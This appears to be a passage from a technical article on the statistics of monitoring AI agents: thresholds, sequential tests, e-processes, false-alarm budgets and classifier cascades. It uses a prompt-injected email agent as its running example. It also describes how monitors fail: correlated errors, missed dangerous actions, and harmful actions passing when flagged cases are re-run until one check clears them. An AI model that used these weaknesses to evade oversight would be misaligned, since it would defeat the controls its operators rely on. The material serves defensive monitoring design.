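The same procedures can limit the miss rate if the operator calibrates on harmful cases and reverses the direction of the search. With conformal risk control, the operator chooses the highest threshold at which (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is within the target, where *n* is the number of harmful runs and *m* is the number of those that raise no alarm. This needs at least 19 harmful runs for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%. The false alarm rate then depends on how well the signal separates harmful runs from harmless ones. In the email example, keeping misses below 5% means raising an alarm after two disagreements, which gives 8.6% false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on MATH, where low miss rates brought high false alarm rates.

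Controlling misses makes sense when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as when an agent is about to make an irreversible payment and the user can confirm it in a few seconds. It also requires harmful examples that are representative of future ones. This requirement is more likely to be met for a model's own recurring mistakes than for attacks, because attackers can change their methods after the operator sets the threshold. Harmless traffic is usually more plentiful and stable, so a guarantee on false alarms is easier to maintain.

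An operator can also set a limit on each type of error. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, using a procedure called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the procedure calculates one p-value for the hypothesis that false alarms exceed their limit and another for the hypothesis that too many failures are not detected in time. It accepts a threshold only if both p-values are small enough, then picks the accepted threshold that gave the most early detections on the calibration set. If it accepts no threshold, the operator needs a better signal, more calibration data or looser limits.

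## Deciding how many samples to draw

More re-runs make the verdict on a single email depend less on luck, but each one uses computation and may delay the email. An operator can fix the number of re-runs in advance or decide after each result whether to do another. Deciding after each result usually takes fewer re-runs, but it requires a statistical test designed for checking results as they arrive.

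### Voting with a fixed number of re-runs

In a *k*-of-*n* vote, the monitor re-runs the call *n* times and raises an alarm if at least *k* of the re-runs disagree with the proposal. If each re-run disagrees independently with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm})=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table applies this formula to the illustrative rates of 5% for harmless calls and 40% for harmful ones.

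| Disagreements needed | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 92.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 66.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 31.7% |
| 6 of 24 | 0.10% | 96.0% |

The 3-of-5 vote raises very few false alarms but catches only 32% of harmful calls. A vote needs at least 24 re-runs to keep false alarms to 0.1% and misses to 5%.

The monitor can end a vote early without affecting the error rates once the remaining re-runs can't change the verdict. In the 3-of-5 vote, three agreements rule out an alarm, so a harmless call needs only 3.2 re-runs on average.

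### When some harmless requests vary more than others

The formula assumes that every harmless call has the same 5% chance of disagreement. Suppose instead that a tenth of harmless calls disagree 30% of the time and the rest 2.2%, so that the average is still 5%. The 3-of-5 vote now raises an alarm on 16.3% of the variable calls and 0.01% of the others:

$$0.1\times 16.3\%+0.9\times 0.01\%\approx 1.6\%$$

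That is 14 times the expected false alarm rate, and nearly all of these alarms come from the variable calls. Adding re-runs makes the problem worse, because they give a more precise estimate of each call's disagreement rate, and the variable calls' rate of 30% is much closer to the harmful rate than to the harmless average. The 6-of-24 vote raises an alarm on 77% of the variable calls, so its overall false alarm rate is 7.7%, about 80 times what the formula predicts.

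The correlation between re-runs of the same call is only 0.15 here, compared with nearly 0.5 in the mathematics tests, so even moderate differences between requests matter. An operator can use the formula to plan a vote, but should set the threshold from the vote counts of real harmless calls, which already include these differences.

### Why sampling until the result looks clear fails

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe explain that a guarantee for a fixed number of samples fails when the data determine when to stop, a problem known as optional stopping. An operator who keeps drawing samples until the result looks clear would therefore lose that guarantee.

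For example, suppose harmless calls have a 5% disagreement rate and the monitor checks the count after every re-run. It raises an alarm if a harmless call would have at least that many disagreements no more than 5% of the time. One disagreement on the first re-run triggers an alarm, as do two within seven, three within 16, or four within 28. The false alarm rate at any single check is at most 5%, but each check gives a harmless call another chance to trigger an alarm, and the monitor never withdraws one. By the 20th re-run, 10.4% of harmless calls have triggered an alarm, and by the 28th, 12.3% have. With no limit on re-runs, every harmless call would eventually trigger one.

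### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s while working on industrial quality control. His sequential probability ratio test compares how likely the results so far would be from a harmful call and from a harmless one. This is the likelihood ratio that e-valuator estimates from labelled runs. In the email example, each disagreement multiplies it by 8 and each agreement by 0.63. After *d* disagreements and *a* agreements, the ratio is

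$$\Lambda = 8^d\times 0.632^a$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches an upper limit *A*, passes the call when it falls to a lower limit *B*, and otherwise draws another sample. The target false alarm rate *α* and miss rate *β* determine the limits. Any sequence of results that ends in an alarm is at least *A* times as likely for a harmful call as for a harmless one. Summing over all such sequences shows that the power must be at least *A* times the false alarm rate, which gives the formula for *A* below. The same argument for sequences that end in a pass gives the formula for *B*.

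$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With targets of 0.1% for false alarms and 5% for misses, *A* is 950 and *B* is 0.05. Three disagreements in a row bring the ratio to 512, and a fourth brings it to 4,096, which is above *A* and raises an alarm. Six agreements in a row bring the ratio down to 0.063, and a seventh brings it to 0.040, which is below *B*, so the call passes. About 70% of harmless calls pass this way, without any disagreements.

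The expected number of re-runs is roughly the distance to a limit divided by the average step, both on a logarithmic scale. For a harmless call, the average step is 0.05 ln 8 + 0.95 ln 0.632, or −0.333. The test nearly always ends at the lower limit, where the logarithm is −2.99, and takes about 9 re-runs. For a harmful call, the average step is 0.556 and the average end point is 6.36, so the test takes about 11 re-runs.

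This approximation ignores how far the ratio passes the limit on the last step. An exact calculation gives averages of about 10 and 13 re-runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 3.8%. The test therefore meets both targets with, on average, about half the 24 re-runs the fixed vote uses. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer samples on average at either of the two assumed rates.

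The calculation assumes that both rates are known and that every call has one of them. In the uneven example, the test raises an alarm on about 84% of the harmless calls that disagree 30% of the time. This alone brings the overall false alarm rate to about 8%, against a target of 0.1%. To avoid these false alarms, the operator would have to test 30% against 40%. The expected number of re-runs would then rise from 9 to about 140 for calls at the lower rate, and from 11 to about 280 for calls at the higher rate.

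Monitors used this approach before language models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) looked for images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier (*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*). They made many slightly changed copies of the classifier and counted how often the copies labeled an image differently from the original. With the largest changes they tried to a classifier of handwritten digits, the label differed 3.9% of the time for normal images and 28% to 59% of the time for altered ones, depending on the attack method.

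Their sequential test limits both types of error and has an indifference region, a range of rates around the cut-off within which either verdict is acceptable. It detected 96.4% of attacks on the digits with an average of 74 copies, and 90.6% on a set of small colour photographs with 86. An operator who doesn't know the exact rates can also set an indifference region, running from the highest disagreement rate that should pass to the lowest that should raise an alarm. A wider region needs fewer samples but leaves more calls without a guarantee.

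### Testing by betting

An e-process guarantees a limit on false alarms without assuming a particular disagreement rate for harmful calls. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the method as a betting game. The game tests the hypothesis that the call disagrees at most 5% of the time. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and bets on disagreement before each re-run. The odds would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%, so a winning bet pays back 20 times the stake.

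Suppose the gambler always stakes 36.8% of their money. After a disagreement, the gambler keeps the other 63.2% and receives 20 times the stake, ending with 8 times as much money as before. After an agreement, only the 63.2% is left. These are the same multipliers as in Wald's test, and the gambler's wealth is the likelihood ratio. The table shows one possible run.

| Re-run | Result | Wealth afterwards |
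|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees | 0.63 |
| 2 | Disagrees | 5.05 |
| 3 | Disagrees | 40.4 |
| 4 | Agrees | 25.5 |
| 5 | Disagrees | 204 |
| 6 | Agrees | 129 |
| 7 | Disagrees | 1,032 |

If the true rate is 5% or less, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1,000. The expected wealth is then at least 1,000 times the probability of getting there, and since it can't exceed 1, that probability is at most 1 in 1,000. This is Ville's inequality. For an e-process *Eₙ* and any *α*,

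$$P\left(E_n\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\alpha$$

A monitor with a 0.1% target can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1,000, as it does on the seventh re-run above. The guarantee is anytime-valid, so the operator can check the wealth after every re-run, stop when the budget runs out, or resume later if the result is unclear.

A poorly chosen stake lowers the power but doesn't affect this guarantee. The 36.8% stake suits harmful calls that disagree 40% of the time. If they disagree only 20% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.05 per re-run, and if they disagree less than about 18% of the time, it falls on average. A smaller stake would do better at these lower rates. The operator can also divide the starting money among several gamblers with different stakes and track the total, which is still an e-process. With two equal shares,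 the better gambler has to multiply its share by at most twice the factor it would need alone to trigger the alarm.

This e-process can only raise alarms. To pass calls early, the monitor needs another gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the call disagrees at least 40% of the time. Each agreement multiplies this gambler's wealth by 1.58, so seven in a row bring it to about 25, above the 20 needed for a 5% miss rate. Passing a call therefore does require an assumption about how often harmful calls disagree.

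The test's hypothesis is about one call's disagreement rate, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit the chance of an alarm on a harmless call that disagrees 30% of the time. Rejecting a 5% rate is correct for that call, but the operator still gets a false alarm.

### Certifying the most common answer

A model's outputs can also take many different values. In research on language models, self-consistency means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, use e-processes to decide when the current leader is reliably the model's most probable answer. Their Martingale Majority Certificate works as follows:

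1. Before each sample, record the leading answer and the runner-up so far.
2. Draw the sample and update two e-processes. One tests the leader against the runner-up, and the other tests the leader against all the remaining answers combined.
3. Certify the leader when both e-processes reach 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error rate.
4. If the sampling budget runs out first, return the leader but mark the result as abstained.

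Recording the leader before the sample arrives keeps the bet fair. The certificate doesn't need to know the leader's true share, because it spreads its bets over every possible share above one half. If it spreads them evenly, *s* matches in a row with no misses give an e-value of

$$\frac{2^{s+1}-1}{s+1}$$

Seven matches give 31.9, which is above the limit of 20 for a 5% error rate, so eight unanimous samples are enough if the first one only sets the leader.

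Close contests take far longer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give an approximate number of samples for a leader with probability *p₁* and a runner-up with probability *p₂*:

$$N\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the email agent chooses the finance list 60% of the time and the director 20%, this gives about 30 samples for a 5% error rate. If the shares are 45% and 40%, it gives about 2,000.

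The certificate saved a modest number of samples in tests on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. With a 10% error rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 39 samples from a budget of 50 and 75 from a budget of 100. Accuracy was almost the same as with the full budget. With a budget of 10, it used an average of 9.7.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also trained the models to give their most common answer more often, which reduced a smaller model's average from 87 to 61 samples out of 100. Like assistant training, this could weaken a monitor that relies on disagreement.

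### Certifying an answer chosen in advance

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test whether one answer, chosen before sampling starts, is the model's single most common answer. This suits the email monitor, because the agent has already proposed a recipient before the re-runs begin. CITE also allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. It certifies the chosen answer when two conditions hold together:

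- An e-process comparing the chosen answer with the most common alternative reaches 3/*ε*. For a fixed stake *λ*, its value is (1 + *λ*)ʳ(1 − *λ*)ᵃ, where *r* and *a* are the two answers' counts. CITE averages this over several stakes.
- A lower bound on the chosen answer's probability is above an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer.

If an answer has not appeared in *t* samples, the upper bound on its probability is the smallest *u* for which (1 − *u*)ᵗ/*u* is at most *ε*/3. With a 5% error rate (*ε* = 0.05), an unseen answer could still have a probability as high as 35% after 12 samples and 12% after 50.

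The Martingale Majority Certificate requires the leading choice to be more common than all the others combined. Suppose the agent chooses the finance list 30% of the time, the director 10%, and dozens of other recipients the remaining 60%. The finance list is clearly the most common choice, so CITE can certify it. The Martingale Majority Certificate is very unlikely to certify it, because the agent chooses other recipients 70% of the time.

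This difference mattered in tests by Ota and colleagues. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified 93% of cases within 512 samples, taking about 234 on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified at most 0.2%, even with 2,048 samples. On difficult science questions, where one model gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many cases as the Martingale Majority Certificate within 1,024 samples. The two methods performed similarly on a hospital emergency-room benchmark where answers varied less, and CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's cases there after about 12 samples on average.

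Neither certificate shows that an answer is correct or safe. In the email example, a re-run disagrees with a harmful call 40% of the time and repeats it the other 60%. The attacker's address is therefore the most common recipient, and both methods would certify it if they drew enough samples.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where voting removes random variation but can't correct a systematic error. If the agent chooses the attacker's address 60% of the time, a majority vote chooses it 68% of the time with five samples and 85% with 25. The monitor therefore has to test whether the disagreement rate is unusually high for a harmless call, which the most common recipient doesn't show.

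### The price of certainty

Some certified rules need too many samples to be practical. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves a guarantee for a rule that stops after *k* samples if the gap between the two leading answers' shares is larger than

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k(k+1)/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here *δ* is the permitted error rate. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 when every sample agrees. At 95% confidence, the expression is still above 1 after 52 samples, so the rule can't stop before the 53rd even if the samples are unanimous. With a budget of 20 samples, it never stops early.

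Mouzouni also tested a simpler rule that can stop after nine unanimous samples. It has no valid guarantee when the results are checked repeatedly, because it uses a test designed for a fixed number of samples.

The minimum of 53 is high because of the bound the certified rule uses. The bound allows for the largest possible random variation, even when the samples show none, and divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping times. In the Martingale Majority Certificate, eight unanimous samples are enough because each one nearly doubles the evidence. No valid test could certify an answer chosen in advance with fewer than five samples, because an answer with a probability of exactly one half appears four times in a row 6.25% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed.

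The average number of samples saved by early stopping depends on the hard cases as well as the unanimous ones. In Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's tests, early stopping saved almost nothing with a budget of 10 samples, which supports Mouzouni's practical conclusion for small budgets, at least on difficult mathematics. Harmless calls to an email agent should usually be much more consistent, which makes early stopping more useful there.

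### What more generations reveal about jailbreaks

A monitor can also check each sample for harmful content instead of comparing the samples. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) gave harmful requests to four small models, including distilgpt2 and versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma. They generated up to five responses per request and counted an attack as successful if any response was harmful. The share of successful attacks rose with the number of responses, but most of the increase came by about the third.

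If a rule counts any harmful response as a success, drawing more responses can't lower the number of successes, so an increase doesn't by itself show that detection has improved. The number of responses needed also depends on how often the harm appears. If a model complies with a request 40% of the time, three responses will include at least one that complies 78% of the time, and five will 92% of the time. If it complies 1% of the time, three responses will include one only 3% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 responses.

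False alarms also build up with each extra response, as they do over the many calls in a long task.

Luo and Gowda also compared a detector that looked for words and phrases typical of successful attacks with one that looked for inconsistency in meaning between responses. The inconsistency detector found more of the attacks but raised many false alarms, especially on models that rarely gave harmful responses. Most of the variation between those models' responses was harmless, so it hid the variation that came from attacks.

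This is weak evidence for choosing three samples in a modern system. The models were tiny, the labels came from simple rules, and only 16 attacks on distilgpt2 and four on Gemma succeeded with three responses per request. The finding about inconsistency is more useful because it matches the prediction from the uneven email example. More samples help only if harmful cases vary more than harmless ones.

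### Working within a latency limit

A sequential test has no fixed end, but a user won't wait indefinitely for an email to go out. The operator can set a maximum number of re-runs and add a third verdict, undecided, for calls that haven't reached either limit by then. The table shows the results of Wald's test for 5% against 40% with different maximums. In every row, harmless calls raise an alarm at most 0.05% of the time.

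| Maximum re-runs | Harmless: pass | Harmless: undecided | Harmful: alarm | Harmful: pass | Harmful: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.8% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| 13 | 88.7% | 11.2% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 79.8% | 3.7% | 16.5% |
| 24 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% |

The error rates depend heavily on what the monitor does with undecided calls. With a maximum of 13 samples, letting them all through would raise the miss rate to 42%. Holding them all for human review would keep the miss rate at 3.4% but interrupt 11% of harmless calls. An operator could hold undecided payments and emails to outside addresses, but let through undecided calendar reminders, which the user can easily delete.

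An undecided verdict is useful only if it is reasonably rare, because a person who receives too many escalations learns little from any one of them. Mouzouni's main method draws ten answers per question and adds a flag when the right answer may not be among them. On three of the five benchmarks in the GPT-4.1 tests, the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of questions, including every question on which all ten answers agreed.

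Running samples in parallel reduces the wait. The monitor could start with a batch of seven re-runs, then run batches of six, five and six for as long as the result is unclear, up to a maximum of 24 re-runs. If it processes the results in each batch in a fixed order and stops at the first limit the ratio reaches, it gives the same verdicts as it would drawing samples one at a time. A harmless call would then need about 1.5 batches and 10 re-runs on average. The last batch sometimes includes re-runs that the test didn't need, but the shorter delay is worth this small amount of extra computation.

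Labelled cases used to calibrate a threshold must go through the same stopping rule as live traffic, including the same maximum number of samples. Mouzouni shows that calibrating with a fixed number of samples and then stopping early in use breaks exchangeability. For example, a monitor that stops at the first disagreement will often report a disagreement rate of 50% or 100% for a call that would have scored 10% over ten re-runs. A threshold chosen from ten-run scores would therefore not give the intended false alarm rate.

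## Keeping false alarms manageable in a large deployment

A false alarm rate that suits a small office can overwhelm the reviewers of a large service. Suppose a service checks a million agent actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions and 80% of harmful ones. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and 8 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

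Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, express this with two numbers. Ω is the odds that an action is harmful, and Λ is the power divided by the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\Omega\Lambda}{1+\Omega\Lambda}$$

Here Ω is about 1 in 100,000 and Λ is 800, so 0.8% of alarms are true. Catching every harmful action would raise this share only to 1%. For half of the alarms to be true at 80% power, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0008%, or 8 false alarms a day.

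### Setting the threshold from reviewers' time and the cost of a miss

The email monitor that re-runs each call ten times shows an operator's options. The table applies the illustrative disagreement rates of 5% and 40% to the same million actions.

| Disagreements needed | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.7 | |
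| 5 | 64 | 3.7 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,030 | 6.2 | 385 |
| 3 | 11,500 | 8.3 | 4,900 |

Two reviewers who can each examine 100 alarms a day could keep up with the alarms at a threshold of five disagreements, but not at four. However, the cost of a miss may justify a lower threshold. If a review costs $5, moving from five disagreements to four costs about $1,900 for each extra harmful action caught, and moving from four to three costs about $24,000. An operator who expects a missed action to cost $10,000 should therefore choose four, which requires about 11 reviewers.

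Gao describes two approaches. An operator can catch as much harm as possible within a false alarm limit, or put a value on catches and false alarms and maximise the difference. The first is easier to apply, because an operator usually knows how many reviewers there are but can only guess how bad a miss would be. Either way, the operator has to confirm the false alarm rate on labelled cases. With the order-statistic rule, a 0.01% target needs about 30,000 harmless cases.

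### What counts as one alarm

A false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts tokens, steps, runs or accounts. If each step of a harmless run has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

An account that makes ten such runs a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run would require a rate of about 0.001% per step.

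The limit on false alarms should be set according to what an alarm affects. If an alarm ends the run, the operator should limit false alarms per run, and if it suspends the account, per account. A per-step limit is enough when an alarm only sends one action back for another try.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how different per-action and per-session figures can look. In its auto mode, a classifier checks riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer include a denial. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce at least one in about 10% of sessions with just 26 checked actions, though some of the customer's denials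 were presumably correct.

Monitors that score every token have many more chances to raise a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system includes a probe, a simple classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations as it writes. A single flag blocks the rest of the response, so the system uses a running average of the token scores to prevent one odd token from stopping a harmless answer.

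Grouping alarms by run can save reviewers time, but only if the alarms cluster within runs. In a deployment of a million steps, split into 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, a thousand independent false alarms would affect about 950 runs. A thousand that came in groups of 20, with each group in a separate run, would affect only 50.

### When a good ranking gives poor alarms

Whatever the unit, the monitor needs a threshold that gives few false alarms and still catches harm. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that one exists, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that give too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but at a false alarm rate of 5% the monitor catches none of the harmful cases.

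In October 2026, Gao reported this gap between ranking and alarms in monitors that read activations. The versions in the table combined the activations with the text visible at the same point.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught with a 5% target | Caught with a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
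| Whether an agent will follow an injected instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

In the first two tests, the monitor stayed within its false alarm targets, but too many harmless cases scored as high as the cases it was meant to catch. The last two tests had the calibration problems described earlier. The 58% result for injected instructions came with a false alarm rate of 20%, twice the target.

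Training a monitor specifically for low false alarm rates can help. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank well only at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a target false alarm rate of 10% it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. The evidence is weak because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for rates up to 5% caught fewer refusals than the original monitor.

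Adding activations to a text-based monitor of high-stakes requests still raised the share caught from 38% to 64% at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Reading the activations adds only 0.067% to the processing time for a batch of eight requests. But in a deployment with a million actions a day, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms daily, so none of these monitors could send its alarms straight to people.

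### Sending alarms to a second check

One remedy is to send every alarm to a slower, more careful check before a person sees it. Suppose this second check has a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms and 7 of the 8 true ones remain. The two values of Λ multiply to 800 × 90 = 72,000, and the share of alarms that are true rises from 0.8% to 42%.

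This depends heavily on independence. Noumi and colleagues model shared errors as a proportion of the first check's mistakes that the second simply repeats. If it repeats 30% and judges the rest independently, the number of false alarms left is

$$1{,}000\times(0.3+0.7\times 0.01)\approx 307$$

Only about 2% of the remaining alarms are then true. Lowering the second check's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely help, because 301 false alarms would remain. An operator should therefore measure the second check's false alarm rate on cases that the first check got wrong, since a low rate on ordinary traffic may not hold for those cases.

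Noumi and colleagues recommend a second check that uses a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. For the email agent, a rule could check whether the recipient's address belongs to the company, without relying on a language model's judgement.

### Why separately built checks fail together

N-version programming relied on a similar assumption, that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested it with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote the programs separately from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random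 inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them, though fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

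Some programmers made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. In other cases the mistakes were different, but the same unusual inputs exposed them.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented these failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds mainly that nobody had shown this. A NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and had also found that failures weren't independent. The Knight and Leveson experiment shows that separate development isn't enough to justify multiplying failure rates, but it covered one small problem, so it can't show how strongly other programs' failures are related.

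Language models used as judges also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would give fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the effective sample size formula the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives this limit for panels of judges.

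### Combining a cheap monitor with a costly one

A second check can also reduce computing costs, because it runs only on the cases that the first check escalates. If the first check costs *c₁* per case, the second costs *c₂*, and the first escalates a share *e*, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

In an earlier design by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. On average, the two together therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for most of it. They then replaced the first classifier with the probe, which needs almost no extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic.

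The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the second classifier's (45%). On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and it supports Noumi and colleagues' advice to use different kinds of evidence.

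*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model examines the rest. Widening the band between the thresholds uses more compute but leaves fewer decisions to the probe alone. An operator can test many pairs of thresholds on labelled cases, discard those that exceed the available compute or the reviewers' capacity, and keep the pair that catches the most harm.

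A cascade can catch only the harmful calls that its first check escalates. If the email monitor used a single re-run as its first check, it would escalate only 40% of harmful calls, and even a perfect second check couldn't recover the other 60%. The first check therefore needs a low miss rate, while the second can remove most of the false alarms.

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two stages. A model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reasons about anything it flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

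| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Here the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, although Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model amount to a single detector. One likely reason is that the first stage's instructions made it overcautious, and many such errors disappear when the model is allowed to reason. The misses are more worrying. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

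### How to read the published rates

The Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. An earlier Anthropic system had a refusal rate of 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their own implementation of the earlier design, so the cascade accounts for only part of the drop. The 0.05% includes any correct flags as well as false alarms. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 500 daily refusals.

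False alarm and miss rates can change greatly with the traffic. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode that varied the possible damage and the level of risk. On 253 actions, the false alarm rate was 19.8% and the miss rate was 81%. The test's scenarios were much harder than everyday programming, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it is a reason not to apply those figures to a different kind of work.

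Miss rates on real traffic are harder to measure. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet measure them confidently for the monitor of its internal coding agents. Much of the difficulty is that harmful actions are rare. In the example of a million actions, the monitor misses two harmful ones a day, so a daily random audit of 1,000 actions that raised no alarm would find one about once in 500 days. Operators therefore have to plant known harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches, but the result is reliable only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones.

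### What an alarm costs an honest user

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after each one.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block and end the task | Loses the session and may have to start again | Costly even when rare |
| Refuse one action and let the agent continue | Usually one retry | The agent may find another harmful route |
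| Hold the action for a person | Waits for an answer | Reviewers become careless |
| Run more checks | A short delay | Repeated errors remain |
| Allow the action and review it later | Little or nothing | The harm may already have happened |

Auto mode refuses a flagged action, gives the agent the reason, and instructs it to find a safer approach. Anthropic notes that a false alarm then usually causes a single retry, but that even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each one ended the session. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

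OpenAI's system for its Astra models reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't have to wait. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may therefore be complete before the monitor finds a problem, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. This makes asynchronous review a poor choice for an email agent, since nobody can recall a message that has reached an outside address. False alarms disrupt some honest users more than others. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a user can sometimes read the findings and let a paused conversation continue, but in other cases, including conversations stopped through the API, the user can't resume.

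Human review depends on people paying attention. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

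The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, so the exact gap may differ elsewhere. But Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission requests in practice, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people look carefully when a request is less routine and contains more to judge. In the example of a million actions, reviewers would see about 125 false alarms for every true one. If they recognised only half of the true alarms, overall power would fall from 80% to 40%.

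### Re-running a case until it passes

Most alarms are false, and re-running flagged cases spares users many of them. But if a single pass is enough to let the action through, each re-run also gives a harmful action another chance. If each check independently flags a harmful action 80% of the time, the action is flagged on both of two checks 64% of the time, on all of five 33%, and on all of ten 11%. The threshold alone no longer determines the miss rate, which approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

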